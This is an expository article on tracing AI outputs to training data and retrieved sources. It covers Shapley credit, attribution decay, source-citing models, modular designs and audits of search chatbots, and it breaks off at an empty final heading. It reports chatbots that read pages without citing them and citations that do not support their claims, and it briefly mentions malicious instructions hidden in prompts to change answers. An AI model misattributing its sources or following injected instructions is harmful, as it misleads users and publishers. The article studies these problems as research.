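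Indirect traces make it harder to define the group. Sarp Kerem Yavuz, an artist and columnist, asked Dai whether a generator could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if the developer removed all of Hockney's work. Dai called the scenario speculative but said that parodies, glimpses and echoes of the painting might be enough (Yavuz, 2026, *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*). In Kaptur's *can ai images be traced back to their sources*, the image-licensing specialist Paul Melcher similarly says that removing one file leaves the work in others, such as reproductions and crops. He argues that if an image is recognizably a certain painting, the information must have come from the training data. A complete test would require removing every copy and imitation too, and somebody would have to decide what counts as an imitation.

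### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value divides the credit among redundant pages by averaging each page's contribution over every order in which the sources could be added. In any order, the model learns the moon's diameter from whichever of the ten pages comes first, and the other nine add nothing. Each page comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each gets a tenth of the credit, and the shares add up to the whole effect.

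This seems fairer than ten zeros, but the result depends on what counts as a source. Suppose one publisher owns three of the ten pages and seven other people own one each. The publisher gets three tenths of the credit if we count pages, but only an eighth if we count owners, because each of the eight owners has an equal chance of coming first. Copying can also increase an owner's share. If two owners have one page each, they each get half the credit, but if one of them posts nine more copies and every copy counts, its share rises to ten elevenths.

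A payment scheme would need a rule for copies. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes RISE, a method that shifts credit from redundant passages to those with unique information. It applies to passages in a model's prompt, not to training data. A similar rule for training data would discourage people from posting copies, but a newspaper might then lose credit for a story because other sites had repeated it.

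Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation because they require a result for every possible combination of sources. Ten sources have 1,024 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion. If each combination required a training run, even 30 publishers would be far too many. Creative Commons reports that OpenMined is experimenting with Shapley values for retrieved documents, where each combination requires only another answer from a trained model.

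### The evidence on text

Dai and Gifford of MIT say it is still an open question whether attribution decay occurs in large language models. They expect that it does, because redundancy is a property of the data and not of one type of model. Common facts appear on many web pages, but a fact that appears on only one page has no redundancy, however large the rest of the training set is. The model that learned the wrong diameter, 2,159 kilometers, from one faulty page would still depend on that page if it had trained on a trillion more tokens about cooking.

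The way researchers measure change would also matter more for text. Comparing the words of a short answer could miss a real effect that would show up in the loss. In a long answer, removing an unimportant page could change one word near the beginning, and everything after it may then come out differently, which could make the page appear to have a large effect.

Experiments that remove a single passage from a language model's training data are still very small. Li and colleagues, who developed the LoRIF index, trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on 1,024 passages, then retrained it 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. They repeated this with 50 random seeds to average out the noise, which took 2,550 training runs in total. They were checking attribution scores at one training-set size. Testing whether a single source's influence shrinks as training data grow would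 mean repeating the work with larger and larger sets. Language models made of separable parts might make that practical.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, studied redundancy in text directly. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from the new documents, so the researchers knew which documents a good attribution method should find. They varied how many documents taught each fact and measured recall, the share of the right documents at the top of a method's list.

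As the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, the recall of TRAK, the gradient method that had failed on Google's large collection, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. That looks like attribution decay, but much of it came from the way the methods calculated their scores. In the usual formula, the gradient for a token shrinks as the model becomes more confident about that token:

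gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p / (1 − p)]

If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient on the left is only 1 percent as large as the alternative on the right. So the part of a document that states the fact can receive almost no score because the model has learned the fact well. The methods also averaged the scores over whole documents, which diluted the scores of a few important tokens with those of many irrelevant ones.

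Yu and colleagues switched to the alternative gradient and counted only the highest-scoring tokens. With 50 documents per fact and an equal number of decoys that imitated the question's wording, these changes raised the recall of a plain comparison of gradients from 0.01 to 1.00. Across methods and settings, recall improved by 35 to 72 percentage points. Keyword search had already done well because each made-up function had a unique name.

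This limits what one can infer from low scores on large models, since some of those scores may reflect a bad formula. It also shows that a method can find a whole set of documents behind an answer even when the model probably doesn't need any particular one of them. Yu and colleagues didn't remove the documents one at a time, so they did not test attribution decay itself. The task was also much easier than tracing an answer through trillions of tokens of ordinary text, where thousands of sources may state a fact to different degrees.

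*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured overdetermination in long documents that a model reads to answer a question. For each of 157 facts, the researchers hid either one passage or chart that gave the fact, or every place where it appeared. For 41 to 56 percent of the items, hiding one place suggested that the model didn't need it, but hiding them all changed the answer. These documents were in the prompt, not the training data, but the same mistake could easily occur with training data, where a fact may have many more copies.

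### What publishers and courts could do with the result

Dai and Gifford suggest that a company might use unattributability as a defense against a copyright claim, since an image that would have come out the same without a particular work seems not to have required access to it. Dai acknowledges the awkward implication that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". But access, in copyright cases, normally means that the defendant had an opportunity to copy the work, and a developer that trained on the work plainly had that opportunity. Yavuz adds that a company could still be liable for the training itself.

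The researchers also describe how to produce images guaranteed to be unattributable, by generating repeatedly and keeping only those with a small enough radius. Gifford told MIT that companies need to adopt such methods if they want to show that their outputs aren't derived from particular people or works. Melcher reasonably objects to presenting this as good compliance. A small radius shows that no single unit was needed, but a developer could pass the test by collecting ten imitations of every work. A company would also need a generator built from separable components, or a great many retraining runs, to measure the radius.

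Kaptur concludes that developers have to create records before training, because nobody can recover the information afterwards. But even complete records wouldn't link a particular output to its sources. Dai and Gifford knew which components were trained on each picture, and the effect of a single picture still shrank as the collections grew.

Publishers have more influence as a group than alone. If three newspapers report the same event and a model needs only one report, removing any one newspaper changes nothing. A developer could tell each newspaper that the model doesn't need its archive, but couldn't say this to all three together. Dai makes the same point about artists, saying that without any artwork there would be no model. A publisher with exclusive reporting is in a stronger position because no other archive can replace its own.

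The law firm Venable (2026) suggests looking at music, where collective licensing and performance royalties already pay people based on samples, proxies, reporting thresholds and negotiated rules. It calls these systems imperfect but workable. A group of publishers could also ask a developer to train one model without any of their archives and compare it with the original. This would cost about $11 million for a model with 70 billion weights, at the price estimated earlier. The comparison would understate the group's contribution if other websites had repeated its reporting, and the publishers would still have to agree on how to divide the money.

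## Models designed to keep track of their sources

Publishers who want to know what their archives contributed to a model need an expensive retraining run, because ordinary training mixes their text with everyone else's. A developer could avoid that expense by designing the model differently. Some researchers train a language model to name the document that supports each answer. Others divide the model into parts and link each part to a subset of the data, as Dai and Gifford did for image generators with their diffusion ensembles. Working models of both kinds are the best evidence that opacity is a choice, but the strength of that evidence depends on what they can trace and how much performance they lose.

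### OpenMined's argument against addition

OpenMined's 2025 position paper *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* attributes the loss of sources to addition. Both 1 + 6 and 2 + 5 make 7, so someone who sees only the 7 can't tell which numbers produced it. Training adds up the effects of documents in the same way. Influence functions are meant to recover information that, according to OpenMined, is already lost. On this view, a better search can't solve the problem, so developers need a different architecture. The alternative to addition is concatenation, which keeps values side by side. The pair "1, 6" preserves both numbers, and someone can still add them later.

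This doesn't account for developers that kept their training data. Someone who knows that the original numbers were 1 and 6 can easily work out what removing the 6 would do. OpenMined also argues that tracing is intractable because the number of paths from the data to an answer grows exponentially with the number of training steps. But MAGIC doesn't need to list the paths, and it accurately predicted the effects of removing data from a fine-tuned model. It does take a lot of computation, which is a better argument for a new architecture than the claim that tracing is impossible.

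Under OpenMined's proposal, called attribution-based control, AI users would choose which sources to rely on for each answer. Data owners would choose which answers to support and how much "intelligence" to give each one, as OpenMined puts it in its introduction to the idea. For example, a hospital might let its records inform answers to cancer researchers but not to insurers. At present, the hospital can only refuse to share its records or hand over a copy and lose control of it. OpenMined estimates that AI systems could draw on about a million times as much data if owners had this control. The estimate assumes that most owners would take part. OpenMined argues that they would, but its paper doesn't include a test of this.

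Anyone with a copy of a model can use it as they like, so OpenMined wants data owners to keep their data, and the parts of the model derived from it, on their own servers. The AI system would send requests to these servers over a network, and cryptography would enforce the owners' conditions.

OpenMined says that nobody owns English grammar or the principles of arithmetic, so an ordinary, shared part of the model could learn those. Separate parts would hold information specific to one source, such as a company's manufacturing process. To separate the two kinds of information, OpenMined suggests differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much any single source can affect a result. Patterns found in many sources would pass through this filter into the shared part, while rarer information would stay out. The moon's diameter appears on thousands of pages, so it would probably end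 up in the shared part, where no page could get credit for it.

OpenMined lists three assumptions that still need testing: that a model can separate common from source-specific information, divide the latter by source, and combine the pieces efficiently. It also accepts that separation may reduce performance. In one experiment it cites, differential privacy lowered a small model's accuracy at reading handwritten digits from 98.3 to 90 percent. OpenMined's best counterexample is RETRO, a 2022 language model that looks up passages in an external database. RETRO has 7.5 billion weights and matched the performance of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But RETRO's own weights come from ordinary training, so only the passages it looks up can be separated by source.

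### Training a model to name its documents

A less radical approach keeps the architecture and changes the training text. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues gave every document an identifier and trained a model to learn it along with the contents. They used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, and 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document combined facts about two to four people, and its identifier joined the first three letters of their surnames. For example, a document about people called Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston had the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh".

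The first stage of training used all the documents, with their identifiers inserted. The second used sample questions about half of the documents, with answers that ended in the right identifier. The test questions were about the other half, so the model had to use links between documents and identifiers that it had learned in the first stage. The software allowed it to output only existing identifiers.

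The position of the identifier made a large difference. The model did poorly on the test when the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document. Khalifa and colleagues suspect it had linked the identifier to the document as a whole rather than to individual facts. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice of source was right for 47.3 percent of the questions it answered correctly. Repeating the identifier also made the training text about 80 percent longer and the model worse at predicting ordinary English. The model did reasonably well with one identifier at the end if it recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier, but this made every answer longer.

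The identifiers contained parts of surnames, so the model might have guessed them from the question. To check, the researchers compared the ten most likely identifiers for pairs of questions about different people with the same surname. The average overlap was only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model was using more than the surname.

### CitePretrain and real documents

The invented biographies were unusually easy to cite, since every fact used a fixed sentence pattern and belonged to one document. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented articles that the models could not have seen before. The collection had about 392 million tokens, and each document's title was its identifier. The researchers continued training existing models with 3 billion to 14 billion weights.

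Adding the titles to the text, which Huang and colleagues call passive indexing, worked badly on most of this material. They developed active indexing, in which another language model writes practice text. To teach the model to go from a title to its facts, the other model picks up to ten names or ideas from a document and writes questions about them that mention the title. To teach it to go from a fact to its title, the other model takes related passages from two to four documents and writes a question that requires combining them, with an answer that gives a title after each claim. The practice text came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times as much as the original documents.

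The table shows citation precision followed by recall, in percent. For Wikipedia and web pages, precision is the share of citations that support the claim, and recall is the share of claims that have full support. For the other two rows, a citation counts only if it names the one expected document.

| Source of the answers | Passive indexing, 7 billion weights | Active indexing, 7 billion weights | Active indexing, 14 billion weights |
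|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 / 24.2 | 30.9 / 31.1 | 40.9 / 41.3 |
| Web pages | 8.9 / 9.0 | 29.3 / 29.5 | 33.2 / 33.6 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 / 2.4 | 32.6 / 33.6 | 34.8 / 35.1 |
| Invented articles | 2.4 / 2.5 | 24.4 / 25.7 | 30.8 / 31.5 |

Active indexing was a large improvement, but even the 14-billion-weight model's citations were wrong more often than right. Strict scoring explains only a small part of these errors. In a check on the invented articles, the cited document supported the answer but was not the expected one in 7 percent of the examples.

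Citing became harder as the wording moved further from the original. Huang and colleagues tested this on 7-billion-weight models trained only on the invented articles. They gave the models different amounts of help and counted how often the top choice was the right title.

| What the model had to go on | Passive indexing | Passive indexing, more repetitions | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
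| Part of the article | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| A question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

With passive indexing, more repetition helped the model recognize an article but not cite it for a reworded fact. Active indexing fixed much of this problem, presumably because its practice text states each fact in several ways. Some of the last drop, from 66.4 to 54.2 percent, probably comes from wrong answers rather than new wording.

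The size of the collection may also matter. Citation precision was 46.7 percent in a version trained only on the invented articles, about 9 million tokens, but 24.4 percent on the same kind of question in the 7-billion-weight model trained on the full collection. The smaller experiment may have used more practice text per article, so size is not the only possible reason. Still, a commercial training set of 15 trillion tokens is nearly 40,000 times larger than the full collection and contains far more similar documents that a model could confuse.

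Active indexing didn't noticeably damage the model's other abilities. Further training on the invented articles lowered its score on a trivia test from 56.0 to 50.8 percent without titles, and to 50.5 percent with active indexing. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the narrow subject matter. The longest run took 320 chip-hours, compared with 43 for passive indexing. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, adding seven times that much practice text would add about $77 million to a training cost of $11 million, not counting the cost of writing the practice text. A developer could save most of that by indexing only sources that people would want to cite, such as Wikipedia, which Khalifa and colleagues suggest.

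### Whether a learned citation reveals a cause

Huang and colleagues argue that a title produced by one of their models is evidence of where the information came from as well as support for the claim. But the title doesn't establish where the information came from, because the model writes a claim and then predicts a title to go with it, using the same weights it uses to predict any other word. If a developer had swapped the titles of two articles throughout training, the model would presumably give the same answers and cite the wrong article for each.

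The models' citations sometimes don't support their answers. When asked why online communities crumble as they become popular, one model gave a good answer but repeatedly cited an article about the far right in Canada. When asked how Boston was dealing with unequal access to technology, the model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which sounds relevant but doesn't contain the answer. Huang and colleagues call this a "title lure". Choosing titles that resemble the claim can't explain all the correct citations, though. Precision was still 40 percent when many other titles resembled the claim more closely than the right one did, compared with 56 percent for the easiest titles.

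Even a correct citation might not identify the text a model learned from, because the models had already trained on huge amounts of text before anyone added titles. A 7-billion-weight model that skipped the indexing stage had a precision of 20 percent on Wikipedia questions, not far below the 24.1 percent for passive indexing. Such a model could give the moon's diameter and cite the Wikipedia article "Moon" because that is the obvious title, even if it had learned the figure from other pages. The citation would be useful to a reader as corroborative attribution, meaning that it supports the figure without showing where the model learned it.

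The invented facts are an exception. A model could have learned them only from the article or from practice text based on it, so a correct citation does identify what caused the answer. But this holds because the facts were invented, and a developer couldn't count on it for ordinary facts. A better test would be to retrain the model without the cited document and check whether its answer changes more often than when a random document is removed. Neither Khalifa and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report running this test.

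### FlexOlmo and removable modules

With FlexOlmo, a model from Ai2 and several universities, that test takes almost no work, as long as the source is a whole dataset (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025). Each data owner trains a separate module. The model adapts a common design called a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several alternative blocks of weights, known as experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Developers usually train all the experts together on all the data to make training more efficient.

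FlexOlmo starts with an ordinary model with 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner receives a copy and gives every layer a second expert that starts out identical to the public one. The owner trains only these new experts and their entry in the router. Because all the owners train alongside the same frozen public model, their experts work together when combined, even though the owners never share any data.

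Seven datasets stood in for private collections: news, creative writing, computer code, academic papers, educational text, math and Reddit posts. Each owner trained on 50 billion tokens. The combined model has 37 billion weights and uses about 20 billion of them for each token.

Deleting an owner's experts and router entry leaves the model that would have existed if the owner had never taken part, because nobody else's weights depended on that data. This provides an exact leave-one-out test without retraining. An optional final adjustment to the router makes the test slightly less exact, because it uses public texts chosen to resemble the owners' data. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks.

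They measured the effect on whole sets of tasks, but the same method would work for a single answer. An operator could ask a question with all the modules in place, then ask it again with each module removed in turn. Even exact Shapley values would be practical to compute, since seven owners have only 128 possible combinations.

The method is much less practical for smaller units. Each owner's module adds about 4.3 billion weights, so 1,000 publishers would need 4.3 trillion, and a module for every author would be infeasible. The trillion tokens of public text also remain as mixed together as in any other model. The modules separate datasets, but the same fact can appear in several of them. If Reddit users discussed a newspaper's exclusive story, its facts might remain in the model after the operator removed the news module.

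FlexOlmo achieves only part of what OpenMined wants. An owner who hands over a module has to trust the operator to remove it on request, and the module might reveal some of the data. In a test on the math collection, Shi and colleagues extracted 0.7 percent of the sampled documents from FlexOlmo, compared with 0.1 percent from a model that had not been trained on them.

To measure how much training on each dataset separately hurts performance, the FlexOlmo paper compares a smaller version of the model, trained on public text and three other datasets, with mixtures of experts trained in the usual way.

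| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, same compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, twice the compute, same data | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo scored slightly higher than the ordinary model when both were trained with equal compute, but 3.7 points lower when both were trained on equal data. The results differ because the ordinary model needs about twice as much computation to train on the same text. A developer limited by computing power would therefore see little reason to avoid FlexOlmo's design, while one limited by good data would lose some performance.

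### PRISM and patterns in the training text

PRISM (Prototypes for Interpretable Sequence Modeling) traces outputs to much smaller pieces of training text, but less directly. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues developed it at Harvard and Guide Labs, a company that builds models meant to be easier to understand, and describe it in *Prototype Language Models* (2026).

Just before an ordinary model chooses a token, it has a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. It multiplies this list by a table, W, to get a score for every possible next token. PRISM rebuilds the list from a few learned patterns called prototypes. During training, each prototype moves toward the lists that real passages produce, so researchers can look up the passages closest to it. The largest version has 1.6 billion weights and 16,384 prototypes, and uses at most 32 of them for each token. The scores are

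scores = Wr + a<sub>1</sub>Wp<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>Wp<sub>2</sub> + …

where each p is an active prototype, each a is how strongly it is active, and r is whatever the prototypes fail to capture. Since the terms simply add up, anyone can read off how much each prototype contributed to a word. In one example, a small version trained on children's stories had to complete a sentence saying that something broken "can be fixed with a little". One prototype favored "bit", another favored "help" and "work", and another favored "love" and "kindness".

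The prototypes affect what the finished model writes. When Ley and colleagues suppressed 86 prototypes associated with sexual content, the average rating for such content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, with no loss of text quality. But this result doesn't show which training passages the output depended on.

The patterns are also broader than individual facts. One prototype is active in a passage saying that the Great Depression lasted until America entered the Second World War, and it makes 1945, 1941 and 1944 more likely as the next word. This explains why the model predicts a year from the 1940s, but not which page it learned the right year from. For the moon's diameter, PRISM might similarly point to passages about measurements without identifying the astronomy page.

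For finer tracing, PRISM uses a version of influence functions. Each training token involves only a few prototypes, so the software can store a short record for it instead of recalculating a gradient. On a model with 124 million weights, this was 470 times as fast as EK-FAC. The two methods' rankings overlapped substantially, but that is weak evidence of accuracy. EK-FAC did no better than guessing when Ilyas and Engstrom checked it against retraining on a larger model. Ley and colleagues leave retraining tests and tracing whole documents to future work. They also note that prototypes appear only in the last step. The ordinary network before that step determines which prototypes become active, and all the training data shaped that network.

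How well PRISM performed relative to an ordinary model depended on the training text. On one collection of educational web pages, the largest version averaged 48.95 percent on seven tests, while an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same 10 billion tokens, averaged 48.89. On another collection, PRISM scored 47.32 against 49.67, and it needed 50 billion tokens to match the ordinary model trained on 10 billion. The design slowed training only slightly, to 97 percent of the ordinary model's speed.

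Adding prototypes to a finished model worked less well. On a scale where 1 means every prototype closely matches real training text, the best attempt scored 0.47, compared with 0.99 for a model that had prototypes from the start. Developers who want this kind of tracing would therefore do better to decide on it before training.

### Steerling-8B and concepts

Guide Labs has also built a larger model, Steerling-8B, with 8 billion weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, say that its outputs can be traced to words in the prompt, to concepts and to training data. The concepts are the most developed part. The company compiled more than 33,000 concepts and used software to label over a trillion tokens of training text with them. A layer near the end of the model expresses each prediction as a sum of contributions from concepts, plus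 a remainder.

The link to training data is weaker. According to Madsen and colleagues, a user can retrieve training text similar to an output. This text may help an engineer find a bad batch of data, but, as in Google's experiments, it may not be the text that most affected the output.

Outside researchers have used Steerling-8B to study concepts. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) examined how examples in the prompt made the model more overconfident, with questions such as "What illness do I have?" The largest changes were mostly in general reasoning concepts, not medical ones. That may help explain the model's behavior, but it doesn't identify an author who could be paid royalties.

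Steerling-8B was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average score was within about 10 percent of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is a respectable result, but the models also differed in data and design, so it doesn't show how much the concept layer reduced performance. To measure that, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the layer at matching levels of compute. They report a small reduction that stayed constant as compute rose a thousandfold.

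### The objection about scale

Nobody has shown that any of these designs works at the scale of the leading commercial models. At an estimated six operations per weight per token, training Steerling-8B took about 1 percent as much computation as training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text. PRISM's longest run took less than 0.01 percent as much. A design that doesn't reduce performance at this size might reduce it in a larger model, so a company that spends heavily on training has good reason not to test one on its main product.

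The builders mainly reply that the trends are favorable. In PRISM, 16,384 prototypes add 10 percent to the weights of the smallest model but only 1.7 percent to those of the largest. Steerling-8B's concept layer makes up 4 percent of its weights, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would be less than 1 percent of a frontier model. They also predicted Steerling-8B's loss from smaller models to within 0.11. That is an error of about 12 percent in the typical probability of a token, so such forecasts could miss a modest drop in performance.

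Shi and colleagues tested their method on a stronger starting model, trained on 4 trillion tokens. With added modules for math and code, it averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for Ai2's ordinary model, which had the same starting point and training compute. That run used about 3 percent of the computation of the 70-billion-weight model. The comparison favors FlexOlmo in one respect, because FlexOlmo uses 2.5 times as much computation to answer a question.

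In CitePretrain, citations generally improved as models grew from 3 billion to 14 billion weights, and they were still improving when the practice text reached 16 times the length of the original documents. Huang and colleagues say they don't know whether the improvement would continue at 100 billion weights.

Most of these replies are about performance and don't show that tracing would remain informative. It may become less so through attribution decay, in which each module matters less as a model gains more of them, because others contain the same facts. FlexOlmo is well suited to testing this. Researchers could give ten news publishers a module each, remove the modules one at a time and then in larger groups, and see how many have to be removed before an answer changes.

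## How search-enabled chatbots cite and pay for sources

Search-enabled chatbots such as Perplexity already cite sources without any of these special designs. They use retrieval, which can link an answer to a page the system has just fetched, but not to the documents the model was trained on.

### From a fetched page to a citation

A retrieval system searches the web or a private collection, splits the documents it finds into passages and gives each passage a label. It puts the labelled passages in the prompt with the user's question and tells the model to attach labels to its claims. Other software then turns the labels into links. For example, *CITECHOICE* (2026), an experiment on AI search, instructed a model to answer only from the documents provided and to label every factual sentence. A model chooses a label the way it chooses any other token, so it can choose the wrong one.

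Developers who use Anthropic's Claude models can get quotations as well as labels. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Citations*, the software splits text files and PDFs into sentences. In one example, a document contains "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When the user asks about both colors, the response links "the grass is green" to the document's first 20 characters. Claude writes a short reference in a fixed format, and software converts it into the quoted text and its location. The quotation should therefore match the document exactly, even if it doesn't support the claim.

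The French company PleIAs chose the opposite design for Pleias-RAG, two small models with 350 million and about 1 billion weights. They write out each quotation word by word, inside tags similar to Wikipedia's footnotes. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a model received three numbered passages about a county tax office and a question about its opening hours. The model gave the hours, cited passage 3 and quoted the relevant sentence.

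A model that writes its own quotations can shorten them to the relevant part. Langlais and colleagues complained that Anthropic's quotations were sometimes as long as a paragraph, which made them tedious to check. But a model can misquote, so a careful developer would search for each quotation in the original document. The benchmark scores for Pleias-RAG measure the accuracy of its answers but not of its quotations. The models were also unreliable at reporting that an answer was missing. When one was asked about the chess player Magnus Carlsen's wife and given passages that never mentioned her, it wrote about Carlsen's life instead.

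### Pages that chatbots read but don't cite

A chatbot can also read a page and leave it out of its citations. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened in 13,929 answers from 11 models. The questions came from people using the comparison site LMArena in March and April 2025, and two models answered each one. The researchers did the audit for the AI Disclosures Project, a research program at the Social Science Research Council. They included Tim O'Reilly, who had argued in 2023 that opacity is a choice.

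For each answer, the study compared the web pages in the model's search log with the pages it cited. Overall, 30 percent of answers cited nothing, and 15.6 percent had no page visits in the log.

| | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Google's Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers tested | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Answers with no page visit logged | 24% | 34% | 2% |
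| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |

GPT-4o seems to have cited nearly everything it read, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI removed uncited pages from the log. About 7 percent of GPT-4o's citations were to pages that weren't in the log. Either the log was incomplete or the model reproduced those addresses from its training.

The researchers also compared models that had answered the same question. For every ten extra pages visited, the model with the lowest citation rate gave about two extra citations and the model with the highest gave four or five. Both were versions of Perplexity's Sonar, and models from the same company generally differed more from each other than the companies did. Strauss and colleagues conclude that the gaps come from design choices rather than technical limits. This is convincing for the number of citations, since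 Perplexity evidently had the technology to give more.

A higher number isn't always better, though. The audit treated every page in the log as relevant, but a model may read a page that contains nothing useful. A company could also close the gap by linking to every page, including the useless ones. Some questions hardly need a source, which may be why 40 percent of the answers about games and creative writing had none. The results also come from models that are now old, tested through the interface for software developers. In limited testing, OpenAI's own search page showed far more website visits.

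Strauss and colleagues propose that companies publish a log for each answer, with an identifier and a relevance score for every page the system retrieved. Existing software can record this. Outsiders could use the log to see which pages a model read but didn't cite, if the company didn't remove any from it.

### Whether the cited pages support the claims

The audit removed citations that led nowhere or didn't match the log, but it didn't check whether the remaining pages supported the answers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked this for the summaries that Google places above its search results. It used a language model to compare each claim with the text of the cited pages and label whether they supported it clearly, supported it vaguely, disagreed about it or contradicted it.

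Several checks of this kind have found serious problems. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that 50 to 90 percent of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support. The figures for whole responses are higher partly because a single unsupported statement makes a whole response fail.

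Newer models also make these mistakes. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved questions in biomedicine and checked 4,649 citations to real papers. Of these, only 37.4 percent fully supported the claim, 46.7 percent supported part of it, and 15.9 percent pointed to the wrong paper. These questions are much harder than most web searches, so ordinary chatbots may do better. Nearly all the papers cited by two of the three models existed, so a reader who only checked that the links worked would have missed the problem. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites research showing that people find answers more credible when they have more citations, even when the citations don't support the answers.

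### Leaving out one passage at a time

Even a citation that supports a claim may not have caused it. Retrieval makes this easy to test, because the operator can remove a passage from the prompt and see whether the model is still likely to give the same answer. The score for a passage is

score = log(probability with all passages) − log(probability without that passage)

Suppose a model reads ten passages and gives the answer "3,475 kilometers" a probability of 0.80. If removing passage 3 lowers the probability to 0.10, that passage scores 2.08. If removing passage 7 lowers it only to 0.78, passage 7 scores 0.03. The answer therefore depended mostly on passage 3, whichever passage the model cited.

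This is the leave-one-out test again, without the retraining. If each passage has 500 tokens, a model with 70 billion weights needs about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations to process the nine passages that remain. One chip can do that in less than two seconds, at a cost of about a tenth of a cent at the prices used earlier. Removing a document from the training data and retraining the model would take ten billion times as much computation and cost about $11 million.

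The cost still adds up when a prompt contains hundreds of sentences and the operator wants to test each one. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined several ways to reduce it:

- The software reuses its calculations for the text before the missing passage, since removing a passage affects only what comes after it. This made the test about 1.6 times as fast.
- It tests whole paragraphs first, then tests individual sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. A paragraph's score was very close to the sum of its sentences' scores, with a correlation of 0.97.
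- A smaller model from the same family estimates how likely the large model's answer is. Scores from a model with 8 billion weights had a correlation of 0.94 with those from one with 70 billion.

Together, these methods made the test more than 300 times as fast, and it then took about a thirtieth of the time needed to write the answer. The fastest versions were less accurate, but they were fast enough for a chatbot service to run on every answer.

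*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) instead removes many sentences at once. The software repeatedly makes a random selection of sentences, giving each an even chance of being left out, and records the probability of the original answer each time. It then assigns each sentence a weight so that the sum of the remaining sentences' weights predicts these results as closely as possible. The calculation favors setting most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 selections were enough for a text with 98 sentences, whereas testing each sentence separately would have taken 98.

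Random removal also credits duplicate passages, which the leave-one-out test fails to do. If two passages give the moon's diameter, about a quarter of ContextCite's selections omit both. The answer becomes less likely in those cases, so each passage gets some credit.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues could check their scores directly, since each check required only another run of the finished model. When they hid malicious instructions in the text to change a model's answer, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential part more than 95 percent of the time. This is much stronger evidence than anyone has for tracing a large model's training data. But an outsider can't easily repeat such tests on a commercial chatbot without a complete record of the passages it received.

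### What the model already knew

A model may cite a page for a fact it had already learned in training. Suppose it gives "3,475 kilometers" a probability of 0.70 with no passages and 0.80 with all ten. The passages made the answer only slightly more likely, so the answer came mostly from training. The model can still correctly cite one of the passages, but the citation doesn't show that the model had already learned the answer, or from which training documents.

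ContextCite can help show whether an answer came from the retrieved passages or from the model's training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that no passage should get credit if the model relies on its training instead. Scores near zero for every passage therefore suggest that the answer came from training, though they could also mean that several passages were each sufficient to produce it. The test cannot identify a training document in either case.

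A medical audit suggests that this may happen in practice. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared Google's AI Overviews with physicians' standards for a good answer. An overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its cited pages supported it, and overviews with no citations scored about as well as those with them. Google's model may have relied more on its weights than on the pages it retrieved, and the researchers add that it may have trained on those same pages. In that case, a page could have influenced the answer through training even if retrieving it made no difference. The researchers also suggest other explanations, such as out-of-date pages, and the audit doesn't establish which is right.

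According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, van Dort and Heuss found in 2026 that whether a model attaches a citation to a statement is separable from whether the cited passage was the statement's source.

### Paying by use or by contribution

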